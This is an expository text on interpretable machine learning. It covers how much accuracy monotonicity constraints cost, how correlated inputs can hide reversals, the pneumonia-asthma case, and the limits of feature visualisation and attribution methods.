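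## How much accuracy does a shape constraint cost?

If defaults depended on the longest run of high months, which Tan's model cannot represent, the model's predictions would stay inaccurate however much data the lender collected. Every constraint carries a similar risk, because it excludes the correct function if it is false. If it is true, it excludes only incorrect functions and can reduce estimation error.

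The constraint cost is the accuracy lost when a constrained model replaces an unconstrained one. It is negative if the constraint improves accuracy.

### True and false constraints

Suppose cold, mild and hot days are equally common, and a household uses 30 units of energy on cold days, 10 on mild days and 30 on hot days. A modeller wrongly requires that predicted use never fall as the temperature rises. With unlimited data, isotonic regression would pool the cold and mild days, predicting 20 units for both and 30 for hot days. The constraint alone causes an average squared error of (10² + 10² + 0²) / 3, or about 67.

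*Sharp oracle inequalities for Least Squares estimators in shape restricted regression* (Bellec, 2015) proves an error bound for isotonic regression with one input that holds even when the constraint is false. *Isotonic regression in general dimensions* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2017) proves similar bounds for several inputs. These bounds add an error due to noise to the average squared distance between the true function and the nearest monotone function, which is 67 for the household. Only the noise error shrinks as the data grow.

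If the true function is monotone, the error comes only from noise. The table shows how fast the worst-case squared error then falls as the number of observations, n, grows, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Constraint | Inputs | Error shrinks like | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 1 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times as much |
| Monotone | 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Monotone | 3 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
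| Monotone | 6 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| Monotone | 10 | n^(−1/10) | 1,024 times |
| Monotone and additive | Any number | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times |

No other method can do much better using monotonicity alone. The constraint restricts the output only for pairs of cases in which one is at least as high as the other on every input. That includes every pair when there is a single input, but only about one pair in 500 when there are ten independent inputs.

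If the function is also assumed to be additive, the error shrinks at the same rate as with one input, though it is larger by a factor that depends on the number of inputs. The error also shrinks faster if the true function has long flat stretches. For a one-input function with k flat steps, Bellec's bound on the error is roughly proportional to k/n, where n is the number of observations.

However, additivity is a much stronger assumption than monotonicity and can be badly wrong. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, fitted explainable boosting machines to 17,379 records from a bike-sharing scheme. The root-mean-square error was 99.8 without pair terms and 49.4 with them. A likely reason is that 8 a.m. is busy on working days and quiet on Sundays, but a purely additive model has to add the same amount for 8 a.m. on both. Pair terms helped less on Koike's other five datasets, reducing the error by 16% for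 Californian house prices and 4% for wine ratings, and raising the AUC by at most 0.008 on three classification problems.

Dziugaite and colleagues analyze interpretability as a restriction on learning. They measure the size of a function class by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its members can label in every possible way. Estimation error shrinks at least as fast as the square root of d/n, where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of training cases.

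Removing functions from a class cannot raise its VC dimension, but it may not lower it enough to help. Suppose each of ten loan applicants has more debt but fewer missed payments than the one before. No applicant is worse than another on both inputs, so monotone rules can accept or refuse them in any combination. The same is true for any number of such applicants, so the VC dimension is infinite. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that learning can still be easy if the class has low capacity on the cases that occur in practice.

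A constraint can also slow learning. If some function in the larger class makes almost no errors, estimation error can shrink like C/n instead of √(C/n), where C is the capacity of the class and n is the number of training examples. With C = 100 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants, that is 0.01 instead of 0.1. A constraint that excludes the near-perfect function may lose the faster rate, and this loss can outweigh the benefit of a smaller class.

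This analysis assumes that nobody used the training data to choose the constraint. In practice, modellers often do.

### Five credit datasets

Koklev measured the constraint cost of monotonicity in models that predict loan defaults and bankruptcies. The directions came from economic reasoning and earlier research, with a check against the training data, and Koklev left inputs with mixed evidence unconstrained. For each dataset and library, Koklev trained one model with the constraints and one without, using the same cases, inputs and range of settings. The cost is the relative loss in AUC:

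cost = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints × 100%.

Koklev also calculated the relative rise in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). To estimate uncertainty, Koklev resampled the test cases 1,000 times and scored both models on the same sample each time, so neither model had easier cases. But each dataset had only one split into training and test cases, so the uncertainty intervals don't include the effect of training on different cases.

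| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained inputs | AUC cost | Brier cost | AUC cost, directions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Polish bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 3.7% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |

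The costs for the intended directions are averages over XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. The reversed directions are for XGBoost only.

Across the five datasets, the constraints lowered AUC by an average of 0.9% for both XGBoost and LightGBM and 0.6% for CatBoost. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 10 of the 15 combinations of dataset and library. On the Polish data, AUC fell by 2.0% for CatBoost and by as much as 2.9% for LightGBM. CatBoost's AUC rose by 0.5% on the German data, but the test set had only 300 cases and the interval ran from a gain of 1.9% to a loss of 0.8%.

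A relative loss in AUC looks smaller than it is, because random guessing scores 0.5. If the unconstrained AUC were 0.95, a 2.4% loss would lower it by 0.023, or about 5% of the model's advantage over guessing. AUC also depends only on how the model ranks cases. For a bank that uses the predicted probabilities to set interest rates or capital reserves, the Brier score is more relevant, and it worsened by about 13% on the Polish data with every library.

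Koklev suggests that the Polish data were costly because there were many constraints for a dataset of moderate size. The theory makes this doubtful, because true constraints should help most when data are scarce, and the smallest dataset showed almost no cost. It is more likely that some of the 41 constraints are false. Many of the inputs are financial ratios, and a ratio such as profit to equity can be very high because a struggling firm has almost no equity left. (The libraries' tree algorithms, which can be stricter than monotonicity requires, may also contribute.)

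Koklev's test with reversed directions supports this reading. Reversing every constraint increased XGBoost's average loss in AUC from 0.9% to 8.6%, so the directions matter in general. On the Polish data, though, the reversed constraints lowered AUC only about 1.6 times as much as the intended ones.

### Why the ablation gap is a ceiling

The accuracy lost to a wrong constraint also depends on how much the model relies on the constrained inputs. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, proved that the loss from a constraint can never exceed the ablation gap, which is the accuracy lost when the modeller removes those inputs.

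The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the output must never fall as temperature rises. A model that ignores temperature gives the same output at every temperature, so it satisfies the constraint. Let F be the full function class, M the functions in F that obey the constraint, and G the functions in F that ignore the constrained inputs. Every function in G is in M, and every function in M is in F. Write E for the lowest error that any function in a class achieves. A larger class can always do at least as well as a smaller one inside it, so

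E(F) ≤ E(M) ≤ E(G).

Subtracting E(F) from each part gives

0 ≤ constraint cost ≤ ablation gap.

This bound holds for any measure of error. It also holds for convexity, unimodality and limits on slope, because a constant function satisfies all of them. A penalty for violations, however heavy, also cannot raise the error by more than the ablation gap, because a model that ignores the constrained inputs never incurs it. The proof requires the class to contain such models. Tree ensembles meet this condition, since a tree need not split on every input.

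A monotonicity constraint can eliminate all the accuracy that a feature would add. Suppose that half of all cases have x = 0 and an outcome of 1, and the rest have x = 1 and an outcome of 0. An unconstrained rule can get every case right. A rule that must not decrease in x gets at least half of them wrong, so it does no better than a rule that ignores x.

The ablation gap is a ceiling on the loss from constraints in either direction, so the loss under Koklev's reversed constraints gives a rough minimum for the gap. On Give Me Some Credit, the reversed constraints lowered performance by 21.2%, so the six constrained inputs must contribute at least about that much. The intended directions lowered it by only 0.2%, which is strong evidence that those constraints are close to the truth. On the Polish data, XGBoost lost 2.3% with the intended directions and about 3.7% with the reversed ones. The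 intended constraints may have removed more than half of what the 41 inputs contribute, or much less if the true gap is far above 3.7%. Training a model without those inputs would measure the gap directly.

These inequalities compare the best functions in each class, and training may not find them. The measured drop in accuracy can therefore be negative or exceed the measured gap.

### Weather, location and wildfires

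Kriuk tested the bound on 26,681 records of fires in Eurasia. Boosted trees classified each fire as a controlled burn, an uncontrolled burn or a wildfire, which Kriuk treats as rising levels of severity. Kriuk constrained the four weather inputs, which were temperature, humidity, wind and precipitation. Some models also used latitude and longitude, without constraints. For the results below, Kriuk took the direction of each constraint from the input's average effect in an unconstrained model fitted to the training data.

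The score is macro-F1, which averages a separate score for each of the three classes. A model scores well on a class only if it finds most members of that class and rarely applies the label wrongly. Kriuk tested the models on randomly chosen fires and, more strictly, on whole 2° by 2° blocks of land left out of the training data.

| Test cases | Unconstrained inputs | No constraint | Constraint | Weather removed | Constraint cost | Ablation gap |
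|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Latitude and longitude | 0.8316 | 0.7843 | 0.7028 | 0.0473 | 0.1288 |
| Random | None | 0.7358 | 0.3888 | 0.3132 | 0.3470 | 0.4226 |
| 2° blocks | Latitude and longitude | 0.6029 | 0.5850 | 0.5602 | 0.0179 | 0.0427 |
| 2° blocks | None | 0.5030 | 0.3713 | 0.3132 | 0.1317 | 0.1898 |

On random test cases, the same kind of constraint reduced accuracy about seven times as much when the model had no coordinates (0.3470 against 0.0473). Climate depends heavily on location, so coordinates can partly replace the weather inputs. A model using only coordinates achieved 84.5% of the full model's score on random cases and 92.9% on the 2° blocks. Kriuk's abstract quotes the 92.9% alongside the accuracy losses for random cases, although the 92.9% comes from the block test.

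The constraints reduce performance by 0.3470, which is 82% of what the weather inputs contribute without coordinates, so they fit these data badly. This doesn't necessarily contradict the physics, because the classes describe types of fire, and the chance that people start a controlled burn may not rise or fall steadily with the weather inputs. A flexible model might also infer the location from unusual combinations of weather, which would be harder for a monotone model.

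Macro-F1 also makes the loss look large. Only 333 of the fires were controlled burns, but they determine a third of the score. The constrained weather model scored zero on them, down from 0.597, which accounts for more than half of the total loss.

Block size also matters. With coordinates included, increasing the block size from 1° to 10° reduced the ablation gap from 0.0942 to 0.0050. The measured cost fell from 0.0456 to −0.0139, as if the constraint had improved the model.

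Kriuk shows that a difference this small could easily be noise. The best function in a class can't do worse than the best function in a subset of it, so the theory fixes the order of many pairs of models. Kriuk checked 318 such pairs and found 18 in the wrong order, with the largest error being 0.0220. Any loss of accuracy smaller than that is too small to interpret, including the 0.0179 for 2° blocks in the table. The real noise is probably greater, since Kriuk used only one random seed.

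This suggests a simple check before measuring how much accuracy is lost to a constraint. The modeller trains one unconstrained model with all the inputs and one without the inputs that would be constrained. If the difference in accuracy between them is within the noise, any accuracy lost by constraining those inputs will be too small to detect, so there is no point in training a constrained model just to measure the loss.

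### What a small cost can mean

A small drop in accuracy from a constraint is good evidence for the constraint only if removing the constrained inputs lowers accuracy much more. If both drops are small, other inputs can replace the constrained ones, and even a false constraint would have lowered accuracy little. If both drops are large and similar in size, this suggests that the constraint is false.

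In Wang and Gupta's model of school donation projects, constraining two inputs left the AUC unchanged. The constraints may be true, or the other 26 inputs may carry the same information. The AUC of a model without the two constrained inputs would help distinguish these explanations.

A small loss of accuracy also doesn't show that the unconstrained model was already monotone. Kriuk measured how often a small increase in a weather input moved the unconstrained model's score against the textbook direction, ignoring changes too small to matter. When the inputs included coordinates and the test cases were random, this happened 48% of the time, which is close to chance. Yet the loss from enforcing the textbook directions was only 0.0501. If an input has little influence on the final classification, the direction of its effect can be almost arbitrary without reducing accuracy much.

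The reason for a small loss of accuracy may not matter to a modeller who only wants to know whether a constraint will hurt accuracy on similar cases. It matters more if the model will be used somewhere new. Coordinates can replace weather records within the region that supplied the training data, but they would be little help on another continent. The inputs that keep the loss small may also carry the pattern that the modeller wanted to exclude.

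### Do accurate, readable models usually exist?

Monotonicity alone leaves most models far too large to read. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) argue more broadly that, in many applications, an interpretable model, which people can follow in full, can be about as accurate as the best black box (a model that is secret or too complicated for a person to understand).

A constrained model can be much harder to find. One example is a scoring system, which adds up whole-number points for a few yes-or-no questions. Fitting an ordinary logistic regression is easy, but limiting it to a few inputs and to whole numbers between −10 and 10 makes the search very difficult. The result can be simple enough to use at a bedside. A score called 2HELPS2B estimates the risk of a seizure in intensive care from six findings, and a patient with three points has an estimated risk of 50%.

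The main theoretical argument is that many different models are often almost equally accurate. The set of models whose error is close to the lowest possible is called the Rashomon set. If outcomes are noisy, even the best model makes many mistakes, and many different functions may be nearly as accurate. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to include a readable model.

A readable model from a small class also has a better guarantee on new cases. Rudin and Carlson give a standard bound for a class with a finite number of models, N. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

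true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 10,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.03 for a class of a million models and 0.11 for a class of 10¹⁰⁰. So if the smaller class contains a model with nearly the same training error, a modeller has good reason to prefer it. Dziugaite and colleagues discuss work by Semenova and Rudin on detecting such cases, where the smaller class reduces estimation error by more than it raises approximation error.

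But a large Rashomon set doesn't always contain a readable model. Koike tried two kinds of additive model without pair terms on the bike-sharing data, and both had about twice the error of the boosting machine with pair terms. Several readable models may also exist and disagree. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can have very different component curves. Someone who reads one of them may take its curves for facts about the world, when a model with different curves would have fitted the data equally well.

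Recent benchmarks provide more direct evidence. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods for tabular data on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1 of doing better on a given dataset. In June 2025, the leading methods were ordinary neural networks and boosted trees. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ranks 99 methods as of October 2026, by which time pretrained networks had moved far ahead. These networks learn from a huge number of other datasets, often artificial ones. They then take the labelled examples from a new dataset as input and make predictions without further training.

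| Method | Elo, 13 regression datasets | Elo, 38 classification datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, tuned | 397 | 1,027 |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | 1,105 | 1,268 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,422 | 1,340 |
| Best pretrained network | 2,395 | 1,929 |

These ratings imply that XGBoost would beat the explainable boosting machine on about 60% of classification datasets and about 86% of regression datasets. The best pretrained network would beat the explainable boosting machine on about 98% of classification datasets and almost every regression dataset.

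Elo ratings count a narrow win the same as a wide one. Cheng and colleagues also report how much of each method's error would disappear, on average, if the user switched to the best method for each dataset. For classification, this was 23% for the explainable boosting machine, 20% for XGBoost and 4% for the best pretrained network. For regression, it was 17%, 11% and 1%.

Rudin and Carlson's claim therefore holds fairly well for classification when the alternative is boosted trees. It is weaker for regression, and weaker still when the alternative is the pretrained networks, which did not exist when they made the claim.

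*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found a similar difference between regression and classification. For regression, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, consistently ranked highest. For classification, there was no stable ranking. A classifier often needs only to put cases on the correct side of a boundary, and many different functions can do that, so it makes sense that the choice of class matters less. The study did not include flexible models, so it cannot show how much accuracy the interpretable ones lose. Methods designed to produce the sparsest models took much longer to train, as Rudin and Carlson would expect.

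Billa and colleagues also cite Kruschel and colleagues' comparison of additive models as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Benchmarks like TabArena may understate the case for readable models, because they score each model before anyone has read it and corrected the data.

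## Can a model satisfy its constraints and still behave against their purpose?

Suppose a lender has two columns for missed payments, one from each of two credit bureaus, and the two counts always agree. The lender requires predicted risk never to fall as the first count rises, but forgets about the second. Training could then return this risk score:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.2x₁ − 0.6x₂.

The model satisfies the constraint because raising x₁ alone by one adds 0.2 to the score. But for real applicants x₁ never rises alone, because each further missed payment raises both counts and so lowers the score by 0.4.

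| First count | Second count | Score | Do such applicants exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.4 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | −0.2 | No |
| 2 | 2 | −0.8 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | −1.2 | Yes |

Such a pattern might arise if the lender had approved people with missed payments only when they had a guarantor, and the data did not record guarantors. Any two weights that add up to −0.4 fit those records equally well. The constraint excludes only the pairs with a negative first weight, so it does not reduce accuracy, and a test on similar records cannot reveal the problem.

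The columns need not be exact copies. If x₂ rises by r on average when x₁ rises by one, the score changes by an average of 0.2 − 0.6r, which is negative when r is above 1/3.

*Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) distinguishes weak from strong monotonicity. Weak monotonicity, the usual definition, requires that the output never fall when the chosen input rises and all other inputs stay fixed. Strong monotonicity requires this however the other inputs change. The strong version would exclude the lender's model, but also almost every useful model. Two applicants with the same number of missed payments would have to get the same score, since neither has the lower count, so the model could not use any other input.

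The lender wants something in between, a score that does not fall when missed payments rise and the other inputs change as they normally would. Whether the model meets this requirement depends on how the inputs are related in the world, which the formula for f does not describe.

In *Multidimensional Shape Constraints*, Gupta and colleagues define joint monotonicity, a constraint for one such case, where two inputs rise together by equal amounts. In a linear model, it requires the two weights to add up to at least zero, so weights of 0.2 and −0.6 fail. Their example is a hotel whose profit is 5ab − 2a + 9b, where a is the number of beds and b the number of guests. An extra bed in an empty hotel loses money, but an extra bed with an extra guest always raises profit. The modeller has to know the right ratio between the two increases. For example, an extra bedroom may add to a house's price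 only if floor area also increases enough. Gupta and colleagues found joint monotonicity difficult to use in practice because, in a lattice model, it forces the calibrators of both inputs to be straight lines.

### Constraining the fit or editing the curve

InterpretML's developers prefer editing a finished curve to constraining its training, mainly because inputs can be correlated. Rich Caruana, one of the developers, gave the example of a duplicated column in the discussion Garve started, and added that the problem affects every learning method. The developers still preferred editing when they added training constraints to the library, as the developer paulbkoch noted in *Version 0.6.0* (2024). The documentation page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* warns that such constraints can hide violations.

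Several users disagreed. Garve felt that editing only changes the model's outputs, much like replacing every negative prediction with zero. He also pointed out that unconstrained models handle correlated inputs poorly. In a test with 10,000 cases and one duplicated column, the boosting machine divided the effect between the two copies, so each looked half as important as another input whose true effect was the same size. Garve concluded that users should deal with correlated inputs themselves. Another user worked in a regulated field and needed the model to be monotone in every input. Caruana agreed that constraining the model during training was the best way to do that, so the disagreement is about constraining only some of the inputs.

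The lender's two columns make it possible to compare the options. Suppose unconstrained training divides the effect equally, as in Garve's test.

| Method | First weight | Second weight | Effect of one more missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Constrain the first column in training | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Edit the first curve afterwards | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Constrain or edit both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

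(The weights 0.2 and −0.6 would fit as well as those in the second row.)

Editing one curve leaves half of the reversal in place, so it doesn't solve the problem either. It also reduces accuracy, losing a quarter of what missed payments contributed to the model's predictions, as measured by squared error on similar records. The lender may welcome that loss, since the pattern came from a flawed approval process. The stronger argument for editing is that someone sees the falling curve before changing it and can ask why it falls.

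Editing does worse than training with the constraint when the constraint is true and noise caused the violation. Suppose risk rises by 0.4 with each missed payment, but the two columns differ slightly and noise has produced weights of −0.1 and 0.5. Editing would flatten the first curve and leave the second at 0.5, so each missed payment would raise the score too much. Training with the constraint would give weights of about 0 and 0.4, because the second curve could adjust. This supports the developers' exception for physical systems, where the modeller knows that the true relationship is monotone.

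Practitioners also disagree about editing models by hand. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) watched seven data scientists use GAM Changer, a tool for editing the curves of additive models. One said that enforcing monotonicity and smoothing small bumps had improved accuracy in deployment. Another thought it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern, and a third worried that anyone could draw any relationship they liked.

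Their example model predicted whether borrowers would repay. Its score rose as the ratio of debt to income went from 0% to 3%, levelled off, and then fell as the ratio went from 8% to 40%. Five of the seven thought the initial rise made sense, because people with no debt often have little experience of credit. Two of those five flattened it anyway. One argued that other inputs, such as the number of open accounts, would capture inexperience. The other said, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt."

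These two aims call for different methods. Applying the constraint during training can shift the penalty for inexperience to the curve for open accounts, as the first person wanted. But applicants with no debt may then still get low scores because they have few accounts. Editing the model after training leaves the curve for open accounts unchanged, which suits the second person better.

### Asthma and pneumonia

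Caruana encountered a more dangerous reversal in a medical project in the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project's aim as predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system with readable rules had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

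According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have denied them the care that had lowered their death rate. The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from the neural network, but they could not tell what else the network had learned, so they chose logistic regression.

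Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten pair terms on data from 14,199 of these patients. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and it learned the same asthma pattern. Its graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had missed both patterns, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive treatment explains them too.

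A monotonicity constraint could have required that asthma never lower the predicted risk. Since the data associate asthma with lower risk, training would probably have set its effect to zero. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 11% of other patients die, and 25% of asthma patients would die if sent home. The constraint raises the prediction for a typical asthma patient from 5% to about 11%, still less than half the 25% risk that matters when deciding whether to send the patient home. The records contain too few untreated asthma patients to estimate that risk, and the constraint restricts only the direction of asthma's effect, so it can't provide the estimate either. Collecting the right data would mean withholding care, which Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, calls unethical.

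Even the 11% isn't guaranteed. The dataset has separate inputs for wheezing and chronic lung disease, and their curves could fall and restore the pattern that the constraint removed from asthma. Deleting the asthma column and retraining has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues, who edited this model with a physician, instead set the asthma effect to zero and left every other curve unchanged. They call this conservative because the true effect may well be positive.

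Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the effect of such edits. The model's predicted risk also dropped sharply for patients over 100, and Wang and colleagues raised it to the level for slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000 patients, this reduced accuracy by 0.0004, which amounts to two more errors. But the edit affected only 28 patients, so it added errors for 7% of them. Both were survivors who the edited model predicted would die, which is the safer kind of error if the model is used to decide who gets a hospital bed.

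For asthma, the constraint would have made one prediction less dangerous but hidden a defect in the data. Any doctor would have said beforehand that asthma is a risk, so the modeller could have added the constraint as routine medical knowledge. With a flat asthma curve, nobody would have had a reason to ask how these patients had been treated, or to examine chest pain more closely. The project found the defect because the model was readable and was not constrained to match what doctors believed.

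Whether this is a defect depends on the model's use. Caruana (2022) considers the original model correct for health insurers, who need to predict deaths under the care patients already receive. The model needs repair only if doctors will use it to choose that care.

### Checking for hidden reversals

The most direct protection is to constrain correlated inputs as a group. If the lender constrains both columns, neither weight can be negative, so their sum cannot be −0.4. This works only for inputs the modeller thinks to include. A postcode may carry the same information as a constrained input, but it has no natural order, so the modeller cannot apply a monotonicity constraint to it.

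Constraining a whole group can also impose false rules. An extra bedroom may really lower a house's price if floor area stays fixed. In the pneumonia data, constraining asthma, wheezing, chronic lung disease and chest pain together would have hidden the effect of treatment more thoroughly than constraining asthma alone.

Another check is to train the model with and without the constraint, keeping the cases and settings the same, as Koklev did to measure accuracy, and compare the curves of the unconstrained inputs. In the lender's case, constraining the first column changes the second weight from −0.2 to −0.4. If an unconstrained input's curve becomes steeper in the forbidden direction, that suggests the pattern has moved to that input.

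However, training can split an effect between near-duplicate columns differently each time, so the modeller should repeat the comparison with several random seeds. The check can also miss a reversal. If the unconstrained model had already put the whole effect on the second column, the constraint would change nothing and the two sets of curves would match. Large tree ensembles and most neural networks have no such curves.

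Measuring the ablation gap has a similar limitation, because removing only the first column does not reduce performance while its copy remains. The modeller has to remove the whole group of duplicate columns.

Changing inputs together, as they change in real life, is the check closest to the lender's purpose. Raising both counts by one exposes the reversal, while a search for violations of the formal constraint would find none. For less obvious cases, Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, plot a model's output against one input while the other inputs respond as an assumed causal model predicts. For a borrower who repays a debt from savings, the plot could lower savings as debt falls and show whether the score rises or falls overall.

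The result depends on the causal assumptions being correct. If the assumed model omits the link between debt and savings, the plot will hold savings fixed and could miss a reversal. Comparing real groups of applicants avoids these assumptions but can raise false alarms, for the same reason that a sound hotel model may predict higher demand on expensive nights.

Realistic changes would not repair the pneumonia model either. Plotting predicted risk as wheezing and lung disease vary with asthma could show that the risk falls, and a doctor would recognise this as wrong for admission decisions. But the model would still have been trained on patients who had received intensive care.

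## Why is a constrained model not enough without a suitable view?

A linear model can recognise handwritten digits fairly well. In MNIST, a standard practice dataset, each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the score for "this is a 0" is a weighted sum of 784 brightness values. A printed list of the 784 weights is almost useless to a person. Weight 407 might be −0.03, and knowing that it belongs to a pixel near the middle helps very little. But if the weights are arranged in a 28-by-28 grid, with positive ones in blue and negative ones in red, a rough blue ring appears around a central gap. The weights for "this is a 3", arranged the same way, trace the curves of a 3.

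The list and the picture contain the same numbers and describe the same function. The picture works because it puts neighbouring pixels next to each other and because people are good at recognising shapes. How much it explains also depends on the function class. In a linear model, a pixel's weight is the same for every image, so one picture covers the whole model. In a neural network, a pixel's effect changes from image to image, so a similar picture would describe the network's behaviour only near one image.

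A linear model is also monotone in every pixel, but someone could know this without knowing which pixels count towards a 0.

### Showing only the extremes

Some views show where a function is highest and lowest. Feature visualisation does this for one unit of an image network by searching for the images that activate the unit most and least. The theoretical part of *Don't trust your eyes* works out how much a person could learn from such a view if they already knew the function class.

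In this analysis, every input and the output lie between 0 and 1. The view consists of the input with the lowest output, the input with the highest output, and those two outputs. The person may use any rule to predict the outputs for other inputs from this information, and the measure of success is the rule's largest error.

A person can always predict the midpoint between the lowest and highest outputs, with an error of at most half the range. No rule can guarantee a smaller error for monotone functions, because for any rule and any monotone function, there is a monotone function with exactly the same view on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range. A person also can't reliably tell whether an output is closer to the highest or the lowest value. The same results hold for neural networks and piecewise linear functions.

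Every increasing function on the unit box has its lowest output where all inputs are 0 and its highest where all inputs are 1. With a single input, a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.01 therefore looks the same as one that jumps at 0.99 in a view that shows only the extremes and their locations. At 0.5 their outputs are 1 and 0, so any prediction based on this view is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Knowing that the function increases makes the view less informative, because the reader already knows where the extremes are and learns only two output values.

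Other classes have the same problem. Every function in the table below goes from 0 at the lowest corner to 1 at the highest.

| What the reader knows | Functions with the same view | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | A jump at 0.01, or a jump at 0.99 | 1 and 0 at x = 0.5 |
| Convex | x, or flat until 0.5 and then a straight climb | 0.5 and 0 at x = 0.5 |
| Linear, two inputs | 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂, or 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ | 0.9 and 0.1 at (1, 0) |
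| Slope at most 2 | A climb over the first half, or over the second half | 1 and 0 at x = 0.5 |
| Slope at most 1 | Only x | Nowhere |
| Linear, one input | Only x | Nowhere |

For convex functions, the paper proves that the error can be at least a quarter of the range. Moving the bend in the table closer to 1 brings the error closer to half the range. For linear functions of two inputs, the published proof covers only weights of opposite signs, but the example in the table shows that two positive weights cause the same problem. A limit on the slope helps only if it is tight. A limit of 1 forces the function to be a straight line, but a limit of 2 allows both of the climbs in the table.

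These are worst-case results. In one experiment that the paper discusses, people who saw such extreme images did better than chance at picking which of two photographs would activate a unit strongly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because for each function on which someone's guesses succeed, the same guesses fail on another function in the class that has the same view. Nobody yet knows how to tell in advance which of the two functions they have. The counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to produce, but how often it does so is unknown.

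### Assigning a number to each input

Feature attribution gives a person one number per input instead of a pair of extreme cases. SHAP measures how much the output changes when an input takes its actual value instead of values from a comparison group, and averages that change over all combinations of the other inputs. Integrated Gradients adds up a network's slopes along a straight path from a comparison case to the actual one. Both methods are complete, meaning that the numbers add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction for the comparison group. They are also linear, so in an additive model each input's number depends only on its own component curve.

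*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive attribution from a complete and linear method does not, in general, mean that raising the input would raise the output, although people often read it that way. For example, suppose a credit score depends only on income, and the comparison group is two people who earn $20,000 and $80,000. Completeness then requires the attribution for income to equal the applicant's score minus the average of those two people's scores.

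| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 500 | 700 | 500 |
| $39,000 | 640 | 660 | 650 |
| $40,000 (the applicant) | 650 | 650 | 650 |
| $41,000 | 660 | 640 | 650 |
| $80,000 | 700 | 500 | 700 |
| Attribution for the applicant | +50 | +50 | +50 |

A small raise would help the applicant under model A, hurt them under model B and have no effect under model C. The attribution is +50 under all three models because it reflects how the applicant compares with two people whose incomes are far from $40,000.

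The theorem treats the reader's task as a test between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises near this case" and "it falls near this case". Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of a correct answer under each hypothesis, for the least favourable model. Using only the attributions, a reader can never achieve

sensitivity + specificity > 1.

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

This result requires a function class rich enough to combine whatever behaviour the reader is asking about, near the case, with any function made of two linear pieces everywhere else. Neural networks of moderate size can do this. The comparison group must also include some cases outside the neighbourhood of the case being explained. The attribution can then take any value while the function's behaviour near the case stays the same, because the function is free to vary farther away.

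A class of models that are non-decreasing in income does not meet the richness condition. It excludes model B, so a reader knows before seeing any attribution that a raise cannot lower the score. Attributions alone could not establish this. But the size of the effect is still unknown, because the class includes both A and C, and an attribution of +50 is consistent with another $1,000 adding ten points or none.

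An attribution of zero is no safer to interpret. Under model A, an applicant with a score of 600 would get zero for income, although earning more would still help. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took near-zero Shapley values (the numbers that SHAP computes) to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measured survival benefit.

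The difficulty also arises with ordinary functions. For randomly chosen curves of the form axⁿ − x, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time, under mild conditions on the comparison group. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. The plain slope did much better on some tabular datasets, as one might expect when the question is about small changes.

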